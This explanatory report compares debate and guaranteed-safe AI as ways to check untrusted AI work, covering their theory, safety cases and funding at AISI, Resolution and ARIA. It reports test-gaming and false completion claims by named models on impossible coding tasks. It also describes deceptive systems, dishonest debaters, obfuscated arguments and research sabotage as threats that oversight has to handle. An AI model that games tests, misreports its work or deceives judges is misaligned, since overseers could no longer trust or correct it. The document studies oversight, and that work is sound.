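# Debate or guaranteed-safe AI: how safety organisations divide their research effort, and why

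## Two ways to check the work of an AI that is not trusted

Debate and guaranteed-safe AI are two AI safety research programmes for using an AI system's work without taking its word that the work is sound. In debate, developers train AI systems to argue against each other in front of a judge, with the aim that honest arguments win. In guaranteed-safe AI, people accept a system or its output only with a mathematical proof, or something close to one, that it meets a written safety requirement. Researchers in both programmes treat the AI as *untrusted*, meaning that they do not accept its output without a check, because it may be wrong or deliberately misleading. An honest system still counts as untrusted if nobody can show that it is honest.

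Much of the organised work on the two programmes began in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that opened in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models and researches ways to make them safe, including debate. Researchers from AISI's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, launched the nonprofit Resolution in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems such as secure software and electricity grids.

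### Work that people cannot check

Part of the difficulty is the volume of work to check. Ammann (2026) writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the current statement of the ARIA programme's aims, that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to verify that software has not kept up. Ammann's example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Reading all 16,000 lines carefully before using them would probably use up a good part of the time saved.

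More reviewers can check a larger volume of work, but on some tasks the reviewers themselves cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies. On the worst of the fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, so asking more people does not help. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without good evidence, carried light. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 were needed to overturn that belief. If developers train an AI on the approval of judges with a similar blind spot, training removes only the mistakes the judges notice.

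Current AI systems misreport their work fairly often when a task is hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own documents, which report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch most such behaviour. A system with a hidden aim would be harder to catch, because it could choose errors it expected reviewers to overlook.

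Developers usually test a model before release, either by running it on a set of questions or by asking skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour. These tests can prove that a model has a problem, but they are much weaker evidence that it has none, because users will try things that the testers did not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it in detail over several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

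### Checking can be cheaper than producing

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the filled grid takes only a minute or two, because the checker just confirms that every row, column and box holds each digit once. The checker doesn't need to be good at sudoku or know anything about the solver, since a grid that passes is correct whoever filled it in. Debate and guaranteed-safe AI both try to make more important work checkable in a similar way.

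Computer scientists make this idea precise with two classes of problems. Roughly, P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. Nobody has proved that NP is larger than P, but for many practical problems, solving looks much harder than checking. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used the two classes as an analogy for supervising AI. People can do some tasks themselves, and so can demonstrate them. They cannot do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) finds mechanical checking attractive because "a proof checker cannot be flattered".

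Verifiable computation, an established field, also lets a weak computer check the work of a powerful but untrusted one, which returns a short proof that it ran the job correctly. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) judged such proofs infeasible at the scale of large language models with the methods of the time. Even if they were feasible, they would not solve the problem here, because they would show only that the model ran as programmed, and its answer could still be false.

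A completed Sudoku is easy to check, but if a solver reports that a puzzle has no solution, there is no completed puzzle to check. Most safety claims are also claims that something does not exist, such as an input that makes a program leak its data or a sequence of commands that blacks out the power grid. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes the same weakness in computer security, where analysts rely on programs called solvers to determine whether an attack on a system exists. A solver can display an attack it finds, but when it finds none, it can only report that result, which may be wrong because solvers have bugs.

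One remedy is to demand a *certificate*, a record of reasoning that is hard to find and easy to check. Philipp gives an example small enough to follow by hand, and it becomes easier still with two light switches, A and B, and four rules:

1. A is on or B is on.
2. A is on or B is off.
3. A is off or B is on.
4. A is off or B is off.

The claim is that no setting of the switches obeys all four rules. The certificate has two more lines. Line 5 is "A must be on", with a citation to rules 1 and 2, because if A were off, B would have to be on under rule 1, which breaks rule 2. Line 6 is "the rules contradict each other", with a citation to line 5 and rules 3 and 4, because A is on, so B must be on under rule 3, which breaks rule 4. With two switches, anyone could check the claim by trying all four settings. With 300 switches, there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe, and finding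 a refutation may take a very clever search. The checker only has to follow the citations line by line, without searching, and each line is simple even if the certificate is very long.

Guaranteed-safe AI relies on certificates, which are proofs that can be checked without trusting the AI that produced them. Debate handles claims that are hard to certify, such as "there is no flaw", by rewarding a second AI for exposing flaws. If the claim is false, a capable opponent should find a flaw and point to it, and the judge then only has to check that part of the work.

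### Debate

*Scalable oversight* means using AI to help people supervise work they could not judge alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as giving an AI accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. In debate, one method of scalable oversight, two AI systems answer a question and argue over the answers, a judge decides which system was more truthful and useful, and training rewards the winner. Irving and colleagues compared debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch two such programs play on from there and count the score at the end. The method depends on their claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and they said that only experiments could show where this holds.

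The arguing can stop once training is over. Users then simply ask the trained system their question, so what they rely on is a judge and a training process that together should have made the system honest. Buhl and colleagues spell out what has to be true for this reliance to make sense:

- The judges must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them.
- The systems must have tried their best arguments in training, and must not have held back some that they would rather people never saw.
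- The rules of the debate must defeat *obfuscated arguments*, long false arguments whose flaw neither side can find, so that the honest side has no way to refute them.

Even if all of this holds, the method only puts an upper limit on the share of bad answers, and some will get through. That is why Buhl and colleagues apply it to settings in which a few mistakes cannot do much damage. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* calls this kind of assurance an *asymptotic guarantee*: a proof that if a process such as training has converged, or settled down, then some claim about the system is true. The proof does not show that a real training run has converged, so researchers need separate evidence for that. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for a system's safety along these lines.

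### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise written specification. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case within the specification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the first director of the Safeguarded AI programme, contrasts code that passes its tests with code that comes with a proof that a small trusted program has verified. Such proofs have long taken engineers a lot of work, even for fairly simple software. The hope now is that AI systems will do that work.

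Guaranteed-safe AI extends this to the effects that an AI has on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues define it by three components: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which guarantees that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Without a world model, engineers can prove facts only about the outputs. They might prove that a power grid's controller never sends a command above some limit, but not that the lights stay on. The strongest guarantee is a proof that no violation can occur, but the definition also allows weaker ones, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

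*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for ARIA's programme, proposed a *gatekeeper* that would keep an AI within limits people had agreed on by checking proof certificates, which another AI could have produced. People would not need to understand the AI, which could remain a black box, or follow the proof, because a program could check it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues estimate that such a program would take only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

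This leaves three things to trust: the checker, the specification and the world model. Philipp's project gives an idea of how far the first two can be trusted. AI agents wrote every theory, proof and line of code in it, and a human only stated what to build and reviewed the specifications. A solver's answer counted only if a verified checker accepted its certificate. The system certified all 3,726 solver queries that arose in verifying 20 software packages. Philipp also found defects in three existing proof checkers that could make them accept false results, so checkers can't be trusted automatically. Specifications are harder to trust. Within limits that Philipp measured, the project's tools stop an AI agent from altering a specification after review, but they don't correct a wrong specification that reviewers have approved. Ammann likewise expects that, as AI takes over the proving across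 ARIA's programme, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

World models are probably the weakest of the three supports. Philipp's project hardly needed one because it dealt with software. A model of a power grid or a hospital has to account for weather, ageing equipment and people, and even a flawless proof about an inaccurate model of the grid gives no assurance about the grid itself. Dalrymple planned for teams of people to audit these models because everything else would depend on them.

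### Safety cases

A developer who relies on either approach still has to convince others, such as a regulator or the company's own board, that its system is safe. Other dangerous industries usually do this with a *safety case*, which AISI, following a UK Ministry of Defence standard, defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for AI systems much more capable than today's, so AISI and others write *sketches*, which set out how the argument would go and identify the evidence still missing. Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results.

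AISI found researchers widely divided on questions including whether scalable oversight will still work on systems more capable than people, and whether formal proofs are practical for the most advanced models. A safety case built on debate depends on the answer to the first question, and one built on guaranteed-safe AI depends on the answer to the second. The table compares the basic forms of the two approaches.

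| | Debate | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the check | Competing arguments about an answer, during training | A certificate for an AI system or for one of its outputs |
| Checker | A human judge, or a model that predicts the judge's verdict | A small trusted program |
| Kind of assurance | A ceiling on the share of bad answers, provided that training has converged | A proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, according to the world model |
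| Main assumptions | Judges are reliable enough; the systems hold nothing back in training; obfuscated arguments do not win; a few errors are tolerable | The world model is accurate enough; the specification captures what people mean by safe; the checker is sound |

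## Which organisations fund and staff each approach

Guaranteed-safe AI has its own public programme, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59m. Debate has no comparable budget. Its researchers draw on wider funds for *alignment*, getting AI systems to act as people intend, which also support economists, learning theorists and others whose projects may have nothing to do with debate. AISI employed several of the best-known debate researchers until 2026, when some of them left to found Resolution. A month after its launch, Resolution announced a grant of up to $160m, roughly twice the budget of ARIA's programme, but debate is only one of many things it plans to work on.

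### Debate at AISI

Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate, left Google DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls starting a Safety Case Team, which AISI then split into several teams because different risks called for different work. AISI could try to break defences that AI companies had already built, such as those against users who want help with a biological weapon. When it began to study how to contain an AI that works against its own developer, no company had defences of that kind, so AISI's researchers had to simulate them before attacking them. They could test alignment even less directly.

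The Alignment Team's output in 2025 focused heavily on debate. In May the team published its research agenda, and Buhl and colleagues published their safety case sketch. In June Irving and co-authors published *prover-estimator debate*, a new set of rules meant to stop a dishonest debater from winning by setting the honest one an impossibly hard problem. Benjamin Hilton, who headed the team, gathered its posts on debate into a "Debate Sequence" on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work.

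Debate took up a fairly small part of Irving's time. Irving estimates that at first about 80% of it went to safety cases and the rest to broad advice. By the end, about 20% went to alignment and 80% to advising most of AISI's research teams.

Irving left AISI in 2026 to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a nonprofit, Resolution. He planned to keep advising AISI. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of AISI's Alignment Team joined the founding group, and Resolution announced that more of their AISI colleagues were coming. Irving and Pfau are two of the debate safety case sketch's four authors. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, but few people anywhere specialise in the theory of debate, so losing two of them at once must have hurt its debate research.

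AISI kept an Alignment team, and in August 2026 it was still offering grant holders help from the team's researchers, according to its website. It is unclear how many people remain on the team or how much of their time goes to debate. Most of AISI's published work on debate dates from before the departures, so it is weak evidence of what the institute does now.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds researchers elsewhere. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international grant fund, with over £15m. This was a lot of money for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the technical alignment and oversight grants of Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, at around $12m for the whole of 2024. (Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, was also Transformer's main funder.)

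The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and two British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA. ARIA, which pays for the main British programme on guaranteed-safe AI, thus also supports a fund that covers debate. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three smaller funders joined them. This brought in another £12m, for a total of £27m, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6m of that, which OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists as $7.5m. Resolution's founders later referred to a £30m project, probably rounding up the same total.

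More than 800 applications for the grants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty succeeded, from eight countries according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The average was £450,000, based on £27m across 60 projects. Some of the money reaches researchers through the partners. For example, Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that a Canadian research programme had provided the grants for two of its projects.

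The fund's list of research questions doesn't show how much of the £27m went to debate. Many of the alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate, including one about finding better debate rules, since every existing version, according to the list, fell short in some way. But UK AISI warned applicants not to read the list as a ranking. Some areas had more detail largely because AISI's own teams and their collaborators had already worked on them, and applicants could also propose projects outside the list.

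The awards with public descriptions point the other way. AISI described three to show the range of the portfolio:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
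- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more awards. One is for a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and the other is for a study of the data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Only LawZero's project looks much like debate, since one part of the system scrutinises another, but the scrutinising part is a checker rather than an opponent arguing for a rival answer. AISI chose three of these five awards for their variety. Together the five show that the fund is broad, but they are far too few, out of 60, to estimate debate's share.

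LawZero is also hard to place because Bengio co-wrote the 2024 paper that set out guaranteed-safe AI, yet the two components of Scientist AI are meant to communicate in ordinary language, which a proof checker could not verify. Resolution lists scientist AI next to debate, as a form of scalable oversight. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, along with Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of interactive proofs, the branch of computer science on which much of the theory of debate draws. In UK AISI's introduction to the board, Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln both praise the project for seeking provable guarantees of alignment, so ARIA's side is clearly not alone in wanting mathematical guarantees.

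When the first awards were announced in February 2026, the government promised a second round that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* also told applicants to expect one. By August, however, AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and the others left in the same half-year, but the timing alone doesn't show that either change caused the other. The 60 existing projects still have their money, but researchers who hoped to apply in the summer had to look elsewhere for funding.

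### Resolution

Resolution began in June 2026, bringing together AISI researchers who worked on scalable oversight and Timaeus researchers who worked on *singular learning theory*, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn and generalise. The Timaeus group included Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi and Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on the theory. The founders reasoned that learning theory might show when and where to intervene in a model's training, but not what behaviour to aim for. They thought scalable oversight might supply that aim, but that it depends on knowing what training is likely to produce.

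Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the organisation would drop the name Sequent, because a friend and former colleague had started a formal verification company with the same name about a month before. The new name refers, among other things, to resolution in logic, a rule that combines two statements to remove something they disagree about. This rule turned "A is on or B is on" and "A is on or B is off" into "A must be on" in the light-switch certificate.

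The founders all had jobs in alignment already, but they started a new organisation partly for scale. They wanted to automate much of their research with AI systems, which takes engineers and a great deal of computing, and they thought one large organisation could raise the money more easily than several small ones. It could also afford better security, which AI companies may demand before sharing their most advanced models. Joining one of those companies would have given the founders access to the models, but they wanted to be free to warn others if they found only obstacles. They also feared being drawn into the companies' more urgent and mostly experimental work.

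Resolution set out to raise $100m to $150m and secured up to $160m from Coefficient Giving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108m and a further $52m that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the work needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (10 July 2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Coefficient is currently Resolution's only funder. Having one funder lets Resolution start quickly but leaves it exposed if Coefficient changes its priorities. Resolution intends to seek larger sums from other donors once it has results to show.

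The money is for researchers' salaries, which are well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, and for computing, though not for large training runs. A small part of the base funding is for grants to other organisations. Resolution wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028, with its main office in Berkeley and some staff working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Much of the work that began inside the British government will therefore now be done in California.

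Debate's place in all this is modest on paper. Resolution listed five research areas that interested it at launch:

| Area | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Debate; amplification, in which people use AI helpers to answer harder questions; scientist AI |
| Learning theory | Singular learning theory and other accounts of how neural networks learn |
| Heuristic arguments | Working out what a model knows from its internal mechanism; estimating the chance of very rare behaviour |
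| Game theory | Designing incentives; the theory of agents, including agents that can read each other's code |
| Personas | Simple patterns underlying a model's behaviour, and how they arise in training |

The organisation planned to start with only some of these and to let the final list depend on which research directors it could hire. Each director will report to Irving but have considerable freedom over research and recruitment. Irving is sympathetic to debate, but the budget for debate will depend on who is hired and on how well it competes with other ideas.

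Some work in other areas may also benefit debate. Resolution gives the example of *equilibria*, states in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. A proof that honesty wins at equilibrium is of little use if training never reaches one, and whether it does is a question for learning theory and game theory. If a Timaeus mathematician spends a year on that question, an accountant could reasonably book the salary to either debate or learning theory, so even Resolution's complete accounts might not show exactly how much money goes to debate.

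Resolution's growth could also make it harder for other groups to keep and hire staff. Its founders acknowledge that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and that other organisations may be trying to hire the same people. They don't currently plan to take on people who need a lot of mentoring, which could leave fewer openings for beginners. Grants to smaller groups may offset some of this, but even with funding, a group would need time to replace a senior researcher.

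### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's programme originally had three parts. The tooling area was to produce languages for writing world models and safety specifications, and software for checking proofs about them. The machine-learning area was to develop AI systems that could use these tools. Teams in the applications area would then show that the tools and AI systems worked together in an important setting, such as an electricity grid or a clinical trial.

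Most of the named researchers are in tooling. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, largely at British universities, with others in Pisa and Tallinn and a few outside academia. Many use category theory, a very general mathematics of how parts combine into wholes, which could help engineers build a model of a grid from models of its components. Others work more directly on the guarantees. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford, for instance, is working on formal certification of AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham is working on certificates for systems that behave partly at random. Together the theorists were to write a single dissertation-length definition of the new languages. ARIA's *Funded projects* showed in September 2026 that at least seven of the 22 projects had closed and at least eleven were still active.

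According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), a notice to applicants, ARIA offered £14.2m for the platform and user interfaces needed to put the theory into use, and expected to divide the money among three to six teams of developers. The call ran from February to April 2025. Another call was for economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how society should govern systems of this kind.

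The machine-learning area was to have the largest single award, £18m for one nonprofit, or nearly a third of the programme's budget. ARIA offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals, but stopped the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed, because it expected ordinary commercial AI to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. The decision seems to have been almost accidental. Dalrymple told ARIA that it followed a conversation in which Dalrymple mentioned to two colleagues that the selection would probably end with no winner, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop it then. ARIA put its effort into a more ambitious version of the tooling instead, and still lists the programme's total as £59m.

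The applications area changed next. By April 2025 nine teams had begun its first phase, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in the medicine supply chain, built mathematical models of the chain, and looked for places where safeguarded AI could help. ARIA had planned a second phase to fund applications in physical systems of this kind, but in 2026 it dropped that phase and turned the area towards cybersecurity. It let the nine teams finish their projects and considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well.

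The programme changed directors during the same months. Dalrymple, who had run it for almost three years, about the normal term for an ARIA programme director, became a technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (30 April 2026) presents such handovers as deliberate policy, on the grounds that a fixed term pushes directors to act quickly and to cut what isn't working. The existing tooling teams kept the same contracts, funding and objectives. In May ARIA published a revised plan with two areas, tooling and applications, and no separate machine-learning area.

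In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA then announced £20m for the new direction, to fund teams that would use AI to prove important software secure. The teams would work in eight-week sprints so that they could adjust their ambitions as AI improved. By 2 December 2026 ARIA was backing eight such projects with £22m, an average of £2.75m each. Their targets range from software that confines AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The builders, or "blue teams", must state which attacks they are defending against and prove the key security properties, and a separate "red team" tries to break what they build.

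ARIA may make more awards. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice for the continuing call listed funding of £2.5m to £3.5m per blue team, with a cut-off on 31 October 2026. In November ARIA still described applications as open, with dates for the next cycle to come. However, it expects to fund only a few projects through this call and may make no awards in some cycles.

ARIA offered £14.2m for the platform and interfaces, though the final awards may have differed. If it spent the full amount, that and the £22m for cybersecurity make up about £36m of the £59m budget. The other £23m or so has to cover the theorists, the social scientists, the first nine applications teams, the unfinished machine-learning competition and whatever ARIA has added to tooling since.

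### Why the totals can't be compared directly

Neither Resolution nor the Alignment Project is a debate programme, so their combined budgets are only an upper limit on what they could spend on debate. The real amount is probably far lower. OpenAI's grant of $7.5m, or £5.6m, implies an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, Resolution's $160m grant is worth roughly £119m, or £81m without the conditional part. The full grant and the Alignment Project's £27m add up to well over twice ARIA's £59m for guaranteed-safe AI, but this does not show that debate has more money, mainly because the two budgets also cover other work.

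ARIA's total is a better measure of its own approach, but it is also imperfect. ARIA originally planned to guarantee the behaviour of AI systems acting in the physical world, whereas the £22m for cybersecurity mostly pays for proofs about software and hardware, written by AI systems. This still fits the idea of accepting an AI's work only with a certificate, and a project to contain AI agents bears directly on safety. But proofs about software hardly need a world model, so the most ambitious form of guaranteed-safe AI receives much less than £59m.

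The sums are also hard to compare. AISI has awarded its £27m to particular projects, ARIA is part-way through a budget that it has already redirected twice, and Resolution will get a third of its grant only if it meets conditions. The sums leave out some spending, such as the salaries of AISI's own Alignment Team and whatever AI companies spend on debate internally. Resolution also pays high salaries and expects large computing bills, so a million pounds may support fewer people there than it would if spent on category theorists at a university.

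Staff numbers are hard to compare either way, because Resolution has a target for its own workforce, while ARIA mostly funds teams at other institutions: 22 in theory, nine in the first round of applications and eight in cybersecurity, plus the software developers. On the available evidence, more separate teams have worked on the mathematics and software of guaranteed-safe AI than on debate, where much of the recent theory has come from a small group around Irving. That group now has access to far more money than it had at AISI, and how much of it goes to debate will depend largely on whom Resolution hires.

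## The case for debate

An AI that learns from people's approval can learn only what those people can recognise. Supporters of debate want to raise that limit by giving the human judge a second AI, as capable as the first, that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes. Their case is partly a mathematical one about how much a weak judge could learn from two strong debaters, and partly a practical one about what a company would have to show before relying on a system trained this way.

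### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

1. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so training pushes each debater towards whatever wins.

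Their example is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one debater sees no statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three.

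A full comparison of the two places would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, covering everything that matters about them, such as the beaches and the weather in August. The debate follows a single path through that tree. The path is informative because each debater steers towards the points that most favour its own answer. If both are good at this, the one who wins on that path would probably have won on the whole tree.

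The rules have to be harsher than those of ordinary conversation to keep debates this short. If Alice responded to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Alice should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Alice learns from the loss to open with Hawaii next time. A debater also loses if a single flaw is exposed, however good the rest of its argument was. It can therefore ignore everything except its opponent's weakest claim, whereas speakers in human debating contests lose marks for every point they leave unanswered.

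Human contests also assign one team the wrong side, whereas Alice and Bob can both choose the true answer. Judges should reward a debater who admits not knowing, if it can defend that admission against an opponent who says the question has an answer. Otherwise training would push both debaters to guess confidently at questions too hard for them.

### How much a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The theorem replaces the human judge with a program that can do only a *polynomial* amount of work, meaning that the work grows as some fixed power of the question's length. If that power is two, a question 100 symbols long takes about 10,000 operations. A program whose work doubled with every symbol would need about 10³⁰ operations for the same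 question, far too many to finish. The debaters have no limit on how much they can compute.

Without help, the judge can answer the questions in the class P. With one AI to propose solutions, the judge can also deal with NP, because checking a proposed solution is quick. An opponent extends the range further. Alice is now right if there is some proposal to which Bob has no good objection, and if the debate has more turns, the objections can meet objections of their own. In symbols, Alice is right about a question q if

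∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on to the end of the debate, where the judge H accepts.

If the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the question, formulas of this kind cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and running a simulation for an astronomical number of steps, as long as its state at any one moment has a fairly short description. The proof of the theorem takes a few lines, because textbooks already show that any PSPACE problem fits the formula above, and the formula describes a debate. So if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can decide any question in PSPACE.

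Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. No trained model plays perfectly, and no human judge is as dependable as a program. But the theorem does show that a judge can be far weaker than the debaters and still get the right answer from them. If people are good enough judges, which only experiments can show, then what debate can achieve is limited by how capable the AI systems are and how well they are trained.

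### A dispute over 1,048,576 steps

The same paper describes how debaters can settle an argument about a very long calculation, such as a count of prime numbers, by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. Suppose, for example, that Alice has processed 1,048,576 payments in a ledger, one after another, and reports a closing balance that is £10,000 too high. Bob disputes it. A judge checking one payment a minute without a break would need two years to go through the whole ledger.

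Instead, Alice has to state the balance at the midpoint, after payment 524,288. Everyone accepts the opening balance and the closing balance is wrong, so there must be a mistake in at least one of the halves. Bob picks a half that contains one, and the other half drops out of the dispute. Alice then states the balance halfway through what remains, Bob picks again, and so on. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, it takes 20 rounds to get down to one payment. If Alice's mistake is at payment 700,000, the debate goes like this:

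| Round | Alice states the balance after payment | Alice's figure | Payments still in dispute | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Right | 524,289 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | Wrong | 524,289 to 786,432 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Right | 655,361 to 786,432 | 131,072 |
| 10 | 699,392 | Right | 699,393 to 700,416 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 699,999 | Right | 700,000 | 1 |

The judge now sees a balance of £81,200, a payment in of £50 and a new balance of £91,250, and Alice loses. Alice could have invented different balances along the way, but that would only have moved the mistake, because a series of balances that starts right and ends wrong must contain an error somewhere. If Alice's total had been right and Bob had been lying, both halves would have been correct in every round, and so would the last payment. A ledger about a thousand times as long would take only ten more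 rounds.

The judge has to look over about 20 snapshots of the AI's working as well as the final step, and each snapshot is usually much larger than a bank balance. The method also fails if the calculation involves chance. In a simulated weather forecast, for example, a dishonest Alice could choose every gust of wind so that each looked plausible alone but together they produced a freak storm. Irving and colleagues left that problem open.

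### What honesty costs

Bob's part in the ledger dispute takes little computation. He processes the payments once, keeps a record of the balances and compares each of Alice's figures with it. If the figure matches, the mistake comes later, and if it doesn't, the mistake comes earlier. The 2018 theorem does not guarantee that an honest debater will always need so little computation. Some problems in PSPACE take an exponential number of steps, so an honest debater might need more computation than any machine could supply, while a dishonest one can make up an answer without working through those steps.

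*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reworked the theory to limit how much computation the honest debater needs. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest debater must be able to win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with an unlimited amount, and the judge must need far less than either. For a calculation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than the calculation itself. Supporters of debate say that telling the truth should be easier than lying, and this definition gives them a version of that claim they can prove for a given set of rules.

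The 2023 paper also included human judgement in its mathematical model. Computer scientists had known for decades how a weak computer could check a single powerful one. But their main theorems apply to problems with an exact mathematical definition, and become false when a calculation relies on a *black box*, a source that gives answers without showing how it reached them. A person's opinion is a black box in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that efficient checking is possible again if two AI systems compete. In the simplest version of their model, a debate can check any polynomial-length calculation that relies on human opinions, and the judge has to collect the same number of opinions however long the calculation is.

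They give the example of an AI that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but no company can pay lawyers to read every page of every draft that the AI produces in training. If an opposing AI pointed out the suspect passage, a lawyer would need to read only a few sentences, however long the contract was.

Another example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice finds the studies, throws out the flawed ones and analyses the rest. Whether a study is clearly flawed is a matter of opinion, so Alice has to state how likely human raters are to agree, say 75%. Bob can halt the debate at any step that looks wrong. If he challenges her figure for a study, the raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close to 75%. For random events, Alice states the odds and then each debater supplies a random number. The two numbers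 together decide the outcome, so neither side can rig it. This deals with the freak storm, but the proof covers only calculations that are not too sensitive to errors in the stated probabilities, because tiny errors in a million of them could add up to a wrong conclusion. If an error can grow by at most a factor K by the time it reaches the answer, the number of human opinions needed rises with K². This version guarantees the honest debater only a 60% chance of winning, but repeating the debate and taking a majority vote increases it.

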